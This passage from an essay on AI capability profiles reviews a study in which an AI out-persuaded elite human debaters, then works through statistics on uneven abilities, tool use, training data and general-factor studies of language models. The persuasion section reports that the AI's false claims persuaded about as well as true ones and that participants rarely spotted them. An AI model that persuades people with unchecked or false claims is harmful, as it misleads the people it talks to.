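The evidence for superhuman persuasion is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

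| Human persuaders | Number | Points of agreement gained over control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament of 1,154 | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Four were world champions. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues assessed each person separately, they estimated that nobody was more persuasive than the AI. They caution that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might people whom the audience already trusts.

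The AI was superhuman at persuading strangers in typed conversations because it wrote more text in less time than the debaters. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

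When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6-pence increase from professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

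These results are strong evidence against the idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in writing. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. In their 2025 essay, they had already discounted tests in which people give a small bonus to charity, because people often do that voluntarily. Changing an opinion is an even smaller sacrifice. A fairer test of their prediction would ask people to do something they would clearly regret, but few ethics committees would approve it for that reason.

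## The argument from uneven abilities, worked with numbers

If an AI's abilities are very uneven, *On Jaggedness* (2026) argues, its average and best abilities will be far beyond human level by the time its worst one matches people. The argument has four premises:

1. The system meets a stated reading of "average human level".
2. Its scores vary across domains with a spread of *s* human standard deviations.
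3. *s* is large.
4. In its strongest domains, the ceiling is high enough for it to pull well ahead of people.

The conclusion is that the system is superhuman in some domains. A weaker conclusion, that it is far better than the average person in some domains, follows even with a smaller *s* and lower ceilings.

On the floor reading, no score is below zero, so if the spread is *s*, the best score must be at least 2*s*. It is exactly 2*s* when half of the domains are at zero and the other half are tied for the best score. A machine with a spread of 1 therefore has at least one domain at +2 or higher.

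The balance reading guarantees much less. A machine that scores +0.46 in nineteen domains and −8.7 in a twentieth has an average of zero and a spread of 2, yet it is never more than slightly better than the average person. To predict how many strengths an uneven machine has, we need to assume a distribution for its scores, and the simplest is a bell curve.

### Measuring the spread

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index of unevenness. It is the standard deviation of the model's scores $z_i$, each measured in human standard deviations above or below the human average:

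$$ s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $\bar z$ is the model's average across them. A model that beats people by the same margin at every task has a spread of zero.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on AIME, a mathematics contest, and 1.02 below it on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. With only two tasks, the spread is half the distance between the scores, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average on the same tasks, a spread of 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and the two human averages come from different groups, since AIME attracts strong mathematicians and the puzzle baseline came from paid online workers.

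The index also clips extreme scores, for example at +3 and −3, so that one enormous strength doesn't outweigh everything else. With those limits, a machine that passes the floor reading has scores between 0 and 3, so their spread cannot exceed 1.5, even if the machine is a thousand times better than anyone at half of the tasks. Clipped scores are therefore unsuitable for testing the strong conclusion, and the calculations below use unclipped ones.

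People's abilities are uneven too. If those abilities were unrelated, a typical person's spread would be about 1, because each test is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Abilities tend to go together, so the real figure is lower. *Intraindividual Variability across Neuropsychological Tests* reports an average spread of 0.87 across 15 test scores, after adjusting for age. *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults* measured the gap between each person's best and worst results on six tasks. The gap was more than one standard deviation for 96 percent of participants and more than two for 52 percent, about what a spread of 0.8 would produce. Some of this variation is luck on the day, so people's underlying abilities are probably somewhat more even than their scores.

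Compared with a person, a machine with a spread of 1 is therefore only slightly more uneven, and one with a spread of 2 is more than twice as uneven.

### Twenty domains

Suppose a machine's scores in 20 domains follow a bell curve with an average of *m* and a spread of *s*. Call the machine "far above average" in any domain where it scores at least +2, which is better than about 98 percent of people. The expected number of these domains is

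$$20\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{2-m}{s}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations.

The value of *m* depends on the reading. On the balance reading, *m* is zero. The majority reading is taken here to require that 15 of the 20 domains reach zero. A quarter of a bell curve lies more than 0.67 standard deviations below its mean, so *m* must be 0.67*s*. On the floor reading, even the weakest domain must reach zero. The lowest of 20 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so *m* is 1.87*s*. This figure describes a typical machine at the moment it qualifies, and a particular machine's weakest domain may be a little higher or lower.

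For example, with a spread of 2 on the floor reading, the machine's average is +3.73. The +2 mark is then 0.87 spreads below that average. In a bell curve, 81 percent of values lie above that point, so the machine scores above +2 in 16 domains.

| Spread (*s*) | Balance reading | Majority reading (15 of 20) | Floor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Under 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
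| 2 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 18 |

*Expected number of domains, out of 20, in which the machine is far above average*

At a spread of 0.5, almost no domain passes on any reading. Even on the floor reading, the machine's best domain would typically be at about +1.9, so a machine can be measurably uneven and still have no great strengths.

The choice of reading matters at least as much as the spread. At a spread of 1, moving from the balance reading to the floor reading raises the expected number about twentyfold, whereas doubling the spread on the floor reading less than doubles it. A bare majority of 11 domains gives results close to the balance reading, with 0.6 domains at a spread of 1 and 4 at a spread of 2.

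On the floor reading, a machine only as uneven as a typical person, with a spread of 0.87, would be far above average in about 7 of the 20 domains. A person with the same spread and no below-average abilities would be just as impressive, but such people are very rare.

The floor reading also raises the machine's overall level. At a spread of 1, its average score is at about the 97th percentile, and at a spread of 2 only about one person in 10,000 would beat that score in a given domain. This supports Grace's remark that such a machine might not seem human-level at all.

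### Better than eight billion people

A machine that is better than 98 percent of people still has about 160 million people who are as good or better. To be superhuman in the strict sense, it has to beat the best of about eight billion. *The power of selection* (2022) gives the rule of thumb that the largest of *n* draws is roughly a one-in-*n* value. On a bell curve, a one-in-eight-billion value is about +6.3 standard deviations. A formula from Chen and Tyler (1999) estimates the expected maximum as $\Phi^{-1}(0.5264^{1/n})$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the bell curve into standard deviations. For eight billion people, it gives about +6.4.

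Replacing +2 with +6.3 in the 20-domain model gives much smaller numbers.

| Spread (*s*) | Balance reading | Majority reading (15 of 20) | Floor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4 | 12 |

*Expected number of domains, out of 20, in which the machine beats everyone alive*

The best of 20 scores is typically 1.87 spreads above the machine's average, and the worst is 1.87 below it. On the floor reading, this puts the best domain at about 3.73*s*, which reaches +6.3 when *s* is about 1.7. At that spread, the machine has a roughly even chance of being superhuman in at least one domain. The same chance requires a spread of about 2.5 on the majority reading and about 3.4 on the balance reading.

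On the floor reading, a machine as uneven as a person, with a spread of 0.87, would be at about +3.2 in its best domain. Roughly one person in 1,700 could still beat it there, which is millions of people worldwide. The weak conclusion therefore requires only human unevenness and the floor reading, while the strong one requires a machine about twice as uneven as people.

It would also be hard to confirm that a machine had reached +6.3. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best person in a human sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. They add that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full scope of human ability. Beating all 1,000 people in a study would show only that a machine was above about +3.1, a score that about eight million people would exceed on a bell curve. Direct contests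 with the best available specialists are better evidence in domains where they are held.

### The same argument in time

Grace expects overshoot because of a version of this argument based on dates. Skills that reach the human average early have years to improve further before the last skill reaches it.

A hypothetical machine has five skills that reach the human average in 2030, 2033, 2036, 2039 and 2042. Each skill improves by half a standard deviation of human ability a year.

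| Year the skill reaches average | Score in 2036 | Score in 2042 | Score in 2042 if progress stops at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | +3 | +6 | +2 |
| 2033 | +1.5 | +4.5 | +2 |
| 2036 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| 2039 | −1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 2042 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The machine passes the balance reading in 2036, and also the majority reading, since three of its five skills have reached the average. By then it is already far above average in one skill. It passes the floor reading only in 2042, when three of its skills are above +2 and the best is at +6. If scores follow a bell curve, about eight people in the world would still be better than the machine at its best skill.

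A skill's lead is its rate of improvement multiplied by the years since it reached the average. When all skills improve at the same rate, the machine's spread, *s*, is that rate multiplied by the standard deviation of the dates when the skills reached the average. In the example, that standard deviation is about 4.2 years, which gives a spread of 2.1. Anyone who expects abilities to reach the average many years apart, and to keep improving afterwards, must therefore also expect a large *s*.

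Speeding up all five skills equally would not shrink the best skill's lead. If they all improved twice as fast from 2036, the last would reach the average in 2039, and the best would again be at +6, because it would gain more each year over the shorter wait. To shrink the lead, developers would have to speed up the weak skills more than the strong ones. If only the two weakest sped up from 2036, to two standard deviations a year, both would be at least average by the middle of 2037, with the best skill at about +3.8.

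The version of the argument based on time fails if skills stop improving soon after they reach human level. In the last column of the table, they stop at +2. The machine still passes the floor reading in 2042, but its older skills have not improved during the extra years, and its spread is only 0.8.

### Other shapes of profile

Real profiles may not follow a bell curve. A machine that is exactly average in 19 domains and at +97 in arithmetic has a spread of about 21. On the floor reading, the model would predict that a machine with that spread is far above average in 19 of its 20 domains, but this one is far above average only in arithmetic.

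A lopsided profile therefore gives less reason to expect many great strengths from a human-level machine, but no less reason to expect at least one. On the floor reading, the best score is at least 2*s* whatever the profile's shape, so an *s* of 3.2 would guarantee a score above +6.3. But if most of the spread comes from one skill, the conclusion depends on whether that skill should count as a domain. It is safer to recalculate the spread without the highest score and see whether much of it remains.

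A profile with a few deep weaknesses is the bigger problem for the balance and majority readings. A machine could be a little above average at nearly everything but very bad at planning, and we could then infer nothing about its strengths from its large spread.

### Long tails and trained experts

The figure of +6.3 depends on human ability following a bell curve all the way to the best person in the world. Extremes often don't fit the curve. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* gives the example of height, which fits a bell curve only up to two or three standard deviations from the mean. If the fit continued, the tallest man alive would be about 2.2 metres tall, but the tallest on record measured 2.72 metres.

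Performance at work may have even longer tails. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, examined 198 samples totalling 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They concluded that a few stars achieve far more than a bell curve would predict. But they measured results such as publications and awards, and early success can bring opportunities for more, so ability may have shorter tails than achievement. Other researchers have criticised the statistical test they used to compare the curves.

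Training can produce a gap even where talent varies little. In a hypothetical foreign-language reading test scored out of 100, the 99% of people who have never studied the language average 10 points, mostly by guessing, while the 1% who have studied it average 80. The standard deviation within each group is 5. Across everyone, the average is 10.7 and the standard deviation is about 8.6, so the average trained reader is about 8 standard deviations above the overall average. A machine 6.3 standard deviations above it would score about 65 and lose to nearly every trained reader, some 80 million people if 1% of the world had studied the language.

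Long tails and training both weaken the strong conclusion. If the best person were at +10, a machine on the floor reading would need a spread of about 2.7 for its best domain to match that. But training makes the weak conclusion easier to reach, because a machine that read as well as the average trained reader would be at +8 among all people. It would also look very uneven if its skill at everyday tasks was ordinary.

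### Weights and lists of domains

The model weights all domains equally. Changing the weights doesn't affect the floor reading, since failing in any domain disqualifies the machine, but it can change the result on the balance reading. The uneven machine described earlier, with scores of +7, +2, −1, −3 and −5, averages zero. If planning, its weakest domain, counts double, its average falls to −0.8 and it fails. To qualify, it would have to improve by 0.8 in every domain, or by more in only some of them. Giving more weight to what AI does badly therefore delays human level and tends to make AI's strengths greater by the time it gets there, while giving more weight to what AI does well has the opposite effect.

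The number of domains also matters. Morris and colleagues discuss lists of 10 to 20 broad mental abilities, 232 work activities and about 14,000 job skills. The machine's lowest score is likely to be lower on a longer list, so its average must be higher to raise that score to zero.

| Domains on the list | Machine's average on the floor reading | Share far above average when *s* = 1 | *s* needed for the best domain to reach +6.3 |
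|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5*s* | 32% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.9*s* | 45% | 1.7 |
| 232 | 2.8*s* | 79% | 1.1 |
| 14,000 | 3.9*s* | 97% | 0.8 |

With 14,000 independent domains, a machine whose abilities were no more uneven than a person's would be superhuman at something by the time it passed the floor reading. But job skills overlap heavily, so a list of thousands of them would amount to far fewer independent domains.

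How finely the domains are divided can also change *s*. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an older result from RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. With two hours for each task, the best AI agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Treating short and long projects as separate domains would show a great strength and a serious weakness, which would blend into a fairly unremarkable score if research engineering were a single domain.

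The same thing can happen at an even smaller scale. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar one. Averaging thousands of questions hides these failures, so broad domains make a machine's abilities look more even than they seem to its users. Listing narrower domains therefore tends to strengthen the argument, but it also makes each superhuman domain less important.

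### Ceilings

Premise 4 can fail because of the test or because of the task. In the figures Morris and colleagues use, people average 6.24 out of 15 on AIME with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a perfect score is only +2.5. On ARC-AGI-1, people average 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8, so a perfect score is about +1.6. Even a flawless machine could not count as far above average on those puzzles, let alone reach +6.3.

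A low test ceiling also reduces the measured spread, so an estimate of *s* from easy tests is probably too low for a machine that gets nearly everything right. A larger *s* would strengthen the argument.

Low ceilings in the tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose that in half of the 20 domains the best people already perform as well as anyone could. On the floor reading with a spread of 2, the expected number of superhuman domains falls from two to one, but the number far above average stays at 16 as long as those ceilings are all above +2. Low ceilings are therefore a much better reason to doubt that a human-level machine will beat everyone at something than that it will beat most people at many things.

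## What makes a machine's abilities uneven, and what ties them together

In the 20-domain model, a machine that only just passes the floor reading needs to be about twice as uneven as a person to have an even chance of beating everyone alive at something. Several features of how engineers build and train machines make the machines' abilities more uneven. But researchers have found that language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which might seem to count against the claim.

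### Speed, memory and copying

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital machines have over brains. They can take in and produce information faster, process it faster, and memorise far more. Engineers can move them to better hardware, copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and let the copies share what each one learns later. Today's language models can take in several books within seconds, whereas a person reading 250 words a minute needs six hours for a 90,000-word novel.

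These advantages help greatly with some tasks and hardly at all with others. Finding one clause in 10,000 contracts depends mostly on reading speed, but a faster machine will be no better at noticing that a colleague is offended unless it already knows what to look for. Copying mainly makes a skill cheaper, because a developer who has trained one model can run thousands of copies, while a hospital has to train each surgeon separately.

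All six advantages grow with computing power, so a machine's abilities should become more uneven as hardware improves. Genewein and colleagues also mention a possible drawback of fast communication, an idea they take from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. People communicate slowly, so they have to form compact ideas of the world and of one another. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may never need to form such ideas, and could be worse at whatever depends on them. Training on human writing seems to give models some of these ideas anyway, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough.

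### Borrowed tools

A language model can also use other programs. It writes a request, another program carries it out, and the result comes back as text. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can send the problem to a calculator, and one that plays chess badly can send each position to a chess engine and play the engine's move. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) says it is no longer particularly difficult to create a program that plays much better than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human player. A general system can therefore become superhuman at chess as soon as someone connects it to an engine.

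Programmers have written excellent software for chess and algebra, but nothing comparable for calming a frightened child. Giving an AI system such tools therefore raises some of its scores a lot and leaves others unchanged.

It is debatable whether a skill supplied by a tool belongs to the system using it. A student who phones a mathematician during an exam hasn't shown any ability in mathematics. But a machine has no natural boundary like a person's skin, and engineers could build a calculator into the program without users noticing. Tools should count when we predict what a system will do, because they affect the result whether or not they are built in. When we compare the system with people, the people should have the same tools, and much of its lead then disappears, since anybody can copy a chess engine's moves.

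A memory aid can skew a comparison between models and people. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used a game in which players open boxes to find hidden tokens and lose points for searching boxes they should know are empty. The models keep no memory between turns, so the researchers gave them a record of all earlier moves. Eleven people who played the game scored 0.90 out of 1 without such a record and 0.98 with it. Comparing the models with people who had no record would have made the models look better only because they had one.

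A system that uses tools still needs some skill of its own. It has to notice when a problem calls for a tool, pose the problem correctly and recognise an absurd answer. The Indian Express points out that pocket calculators were much faster than people at sums but could not replace accountants.

### Training data

A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its knowledge can be broader than any person's. But the text covers some activities much better than others. According to The Indian Express, the internet records in great detail what people do online but contains comparatively little about what they do in the physical world.

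*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows on a small scale how gaps in the data become gaps in ability. Bhatia trained a small model of the kind behind ChatGPT on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Its only training data were a million random starting boards, each followed by the moves that solved it. The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 random test boards. It can't simply have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

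Bhatia next gave the model a board one move from being solved. The model made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a stuck tile. It also failed when the board was already solved and it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent.

The model failed on easy boards because it was trained on random ones, which are almost never easy. Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model probably never started from one in its million training boards, though every training solution passed through nearly solved boards at the end. A child learning the puzzle would master these boards first. The experiment shows that a model can be excellent at hard problems and useless at easy ones of the same kind simply because of which examples it saw. It doesn't show how large such gaps are in commercial systems, because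 Bhatia's model is tiny and was trained only on this puzzle.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their models on text and then train them further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful methods more likely. This works best when checking is easy and automatic, as it is for a mathematics problem with a known answer or software that must pass a set of tests. It works less well for a task like writing a funeral speech, because no program can reliably check whether the speech comforted the family.

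Checkable tasks also let a system surpass the people it learns from. A model trained only to imitate people is not directly rewarded for outperforming them, but a model rewarded for winning or for correct answers can discover methods that nobody has shown it. Goldfeder and colleagues make this point about systems that pursue well-defined goals, for example by playing against themselves. Reinforcement learning should therefore raise scores fastest, and furthest above the human range, in domains where results are easy to check.

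The Indian Express gives an example of the contrast. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's top school students. Months later, a software engineer told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive, and they told him to walk. It is hard to imagine an Olympiad medallist making that mistake, although one trick question proves little and newer models may well answer it correctly.

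This source of unevenness may shrink as developers find ways to check more kinds of work. The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, says in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that developers are already investing heavily in practice environments for particular industries.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that computers often struggle with what people find easy and do well at what people find hard. Walking across a cluttered room is easy for most adults but hard for a robot, while the reverse is true of chess. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this to evolution, which refined skills like movement and vision because survival depended on them. Survival didn't depend on chess or long division, so people are poor at them and a machine can easily do better.

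Part of a machine's unevenness therefore comes from the people it is measured against. A score of zero is a very high standard in seeing or moving but a low one in mental arithmetic. Goldfeder and colleagues even say that Carlsen isn't good at chess, only good for a human.

Besides evolution, a scarcity of training data could explain the gap, since people rarely write down how they keep their balance or read a face. The gap may close quickly if missing data are the main problem, because companies can buy or record more, but it will take longer if evolution has found solutions that are hard to rediscover.

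The paradox's effect on the claim also depends on which domains are counted. Most definitions of human-level AI cover only mental work. They leave out walking and grasping, where machines are weak, which makes the standard easier to meet. A machine could therefore meet it while exceeding humans by less in the domains where it is strong.

### The general factor in people

All these causes make abilities more uneven, but in people, different abilities are also correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

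Statisticians summarise such a pattern with a general factor, a single score for each person that accounts for as much as possible of the differences on all the tests. The share of variance shows how much it accounts for. The simplest way to calculate such a score is called principal component analysis. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the share is

$$r+\frac{1-r}{k}$$

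If every pair of tests in a set of ten had a correlation of 0.5, one score would account for 55 percent of the differences between people. Published estimates for human tests are mostly between 40 and 60 percent. One score would account for 1/*k* of the differences even if the *k* tests were unrelated, which is 25 percent for four tests, so a high share is less impressive when it comes from only a few tests.

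Psychologists disagree about what causes the pattern. Some think the cause is one underlying capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others think that different tests draw on overlapping smaller skills, or that skills help one another develop. On these last two views, the general factor is a useful summary of test scores but not a single capacity in the brain.

Whatever its cause, the general factor makes people's profiles flatter. If tests correlate at 0.5, a typical person's spread across many of them is about 0.7 standard deviations instead of 1. This works because the average person scores zero on every test by definition, which isn't true of machines.

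### The general factor in language models

Several studies have treated language models as if they were people taking a battery of tests. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and subject knowledge. The average correlation between test scores was 0.73, well above the human figure. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) covers 77 models from 21 families. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyses 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks. Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

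| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Not given | Not given | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern outside English, with one component explaining 75 percent of the differences between models on eight sets of tasks in Danish.

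The studies don't always agree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* describes two analyses from 2023. One found a single general factor, and the other found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes the conflict to tests that don't meet the conditions for such an analysis. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because the three factors are related. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, so a broader factor could underlie both.

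These figures may exaggerate how closely models' abilities are connected. Ilić and Gignac note that their tests covered a narrower range than human intelligence tests and left out spatial ability. Their tests were also unusually reliable, partly because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. When they looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

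Age has a similar effect. If a psychologist tested children between five and fifteen, the older ones would do better at almost everything, which would make the general factor look very strong. Studies of language models often mix old and new models in the same way, and Epoch AI warns that this raises the correlations between benchmarks. When Krakauer removed the general improvement over time, one factor still explained 77 percent of the variance, down from 90 percent, so that improvement is only part of the explanation.

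The factor may be weaker among recent models. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it explained 92 percent of the differences between models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before they answer. He suggests that models have started to hand over reasoning to tools. But he admits that the later group, with only four models, is too small to confirm a change. Random scores could easily produce a similar figure. His benchmark scores also don't record which models used which tools.

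### Better at most things, but not flat

A strong general factor across models shows that better models are better at most things, but any one model's abilities can still be uneven. The invented scores below are in human standard deviations.

| | Arithmetic | Vocabulary | Reading faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| Newer model | +5 | +2 | −1 |

The newer model is two standard deviations better than the older one on every test, so one factor accounts for all the differences between them. Yet each model's scores have a spread of about 2.4, roughly three times a typical person's. A third version that was another standard deviation better on every test would score +6, +3 and 0, and so would pass the floor reading.

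Models can also have nearly flat profiles without a general factor. Two models whose scores all lie between −0.3 and +0.3 might rank in opposite orders on different tests, but each would still be almost as flat as the exactly average machine.

A general formula makes it clear why the two questions are separate. Suppose that model *i* has the score

$$z_{ij}=a_j+b_j g_i+e_{ij}$$

on test *j*. Here $g_i$ is the model's general ability, $b_j$ is how much that ability helps on the test, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to this model and test. The term $a_j$ is the advantage or handicap that all the models share on the test compared with people. Correlations ignore $a_j$, because adding the same number to every model's score changes no correlation. But a model's spread depends heavily on it. Most of the causes of unevenness described above, such as fast hardware or a lack of data about the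 physical world, affect all language models in similar ways and so go mainly into $a_j$. Studies that compare models only with one another will miss them.

Haznitrama and colleagues confirmed a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, then gave ten models some tests for which human scores were available. One was Raven's matrices, which involves working out the rule behind a grid of patterns and filling in the missing cell. People averaged 81 percent on a version with pictures, but only 43 or 44 percent, depending on the answer format, on one with letters and symbols. The models did better with symbols than with pictures. In the box-searching game, several models scored close to zero on the hardest picture version even when given the full record of moves. People given that record score almost perfectly.

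The human groups were very small, with nine people for each format of the symbol puzzles. The two versions also used different puzzles, and the symbol puzzles may simply have been harder. But the models took the same two sets and did worse on the other set, so their difficulties don't follow the human pattern.

### Why scores rise together

In her argument for overshoot, Grace assumed that skills develop independently. The general factor suggests that they don't, but her conclusion holds as long as they reach the human average at different times. The five skills in the earlier timetable improved at exactly the same rate, so versions of that machine from different years would show a perfect general factor, yet the skills reached the average at different times over a twelve-year period.

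How long the gaps last depends partly on why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability underlies apparently unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each ability needs separate work, but customers want many abilities, so developers work on them all at once.

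Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker component of its data. This component separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on computers from models that are good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models at the computer-use end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and similar work, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

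In a contingent world, developers could work directly on a machine's weakest skill and raise it to the human average without improving the others, but in a deep world anything that helped the weakest skill would also help the strongest. A single underlying ability would therefore make a machine more likely to be superhuman at something by the time it passes the floor reading, unless its strong skills had already reached their ceilings or its weak ones gained more from each improvement.

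### Whether there is a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea that "overall human level" is a definite point on a scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no natural way to list or weight them. If someone built a model that gave a machine an exact score for general intelligence, someone else could always build an equally plausible model that gave it a very different score.

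A real general factor could partly solve this problem by supplying the weights, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists even in people. The factor found in language models wouldn't help much either, because it ranks models against one another and doesn't place people in that ranking. IQ tests are similarly limited, because a person's high score may go along with abilities the test doesn't measure, but there is no reason to assume that the same abilities go together in a machine.

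Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which surpass people in at least one ability and fall short in others. Schneider counts today's chatbots among them. She points out that even if developers fixed all the chatbots' weaknesses, the chatbots would still have to be "dumbed down" to behave like a normal human, much as Turing's machine had to make mistakes in arithmetic. She concludes that AI could become superintelligent without first resembling an ordinary person.

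This criticism is most serious for the balance reading, which requires weights. Doubling the weight of planning was enough to make the uneven machine fail that reading, so Model X and Model Y can give different results even in a very simple case. The floor reading requires no weights, but somebody still has to choose the list of domains and the people who set the average.

An arbitrary scale can still be useful for prediction. Statisticians measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods. No basket is uniquely correct, but once they have published one, economists can forecast its price and later check whether they were right. Forecasters of human-level AI can do the same if they state the weight they give each ability as well as their baseline. If many reasonable choices give similar dates, the choice matters little, but if the dates are decades apart, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right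 that the term "human level" obscures more than it conveys, and forecasters should predict each ability separately.

### Specialists and generalists

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, doubt that a single general system is the right goal. They argue that people are specialists too, adapted to a small range of tasks and unaware of how much lies outside it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

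They expect specialised machines to outperform general ones for a similar reason. A system with limited resources can do better at one task if it doesn't have to divide them among many. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. They also point to AlphaFold, a program that made large gains in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built it for that alone. They argue that tasks as different as predicting protein shapes and doing laundry should go to separate AIs.

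The theorem only weakly supports this, because it covers all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about have a lot in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. Epoch AI notes that general language models overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. AlphaFold is better evidence, but it shows only that specialised programs do better at some tasks.

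If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, a general system will usually be worse than the best specialist system at any given task. But it may still be better than every human at that task, and it can also call on the specialist systems. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest combining specialised systems where a job needs several. A language model of modest ability with access to AlphaFold and a chess engine would be superhuman at predicting protein structures and playing chess, provided that abilities supplied by other systems count.

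## The human range compared with other animals

How uneven a machine's abilities must be for it to surpass everyone at some task depends on how much human performance at that task varies. If the worst and best human performances are close together, a machine can easily fall outside that range. A well-known argument that the human range is narrow starts by comparing humans with other animals.

### From the mouse to Einstein

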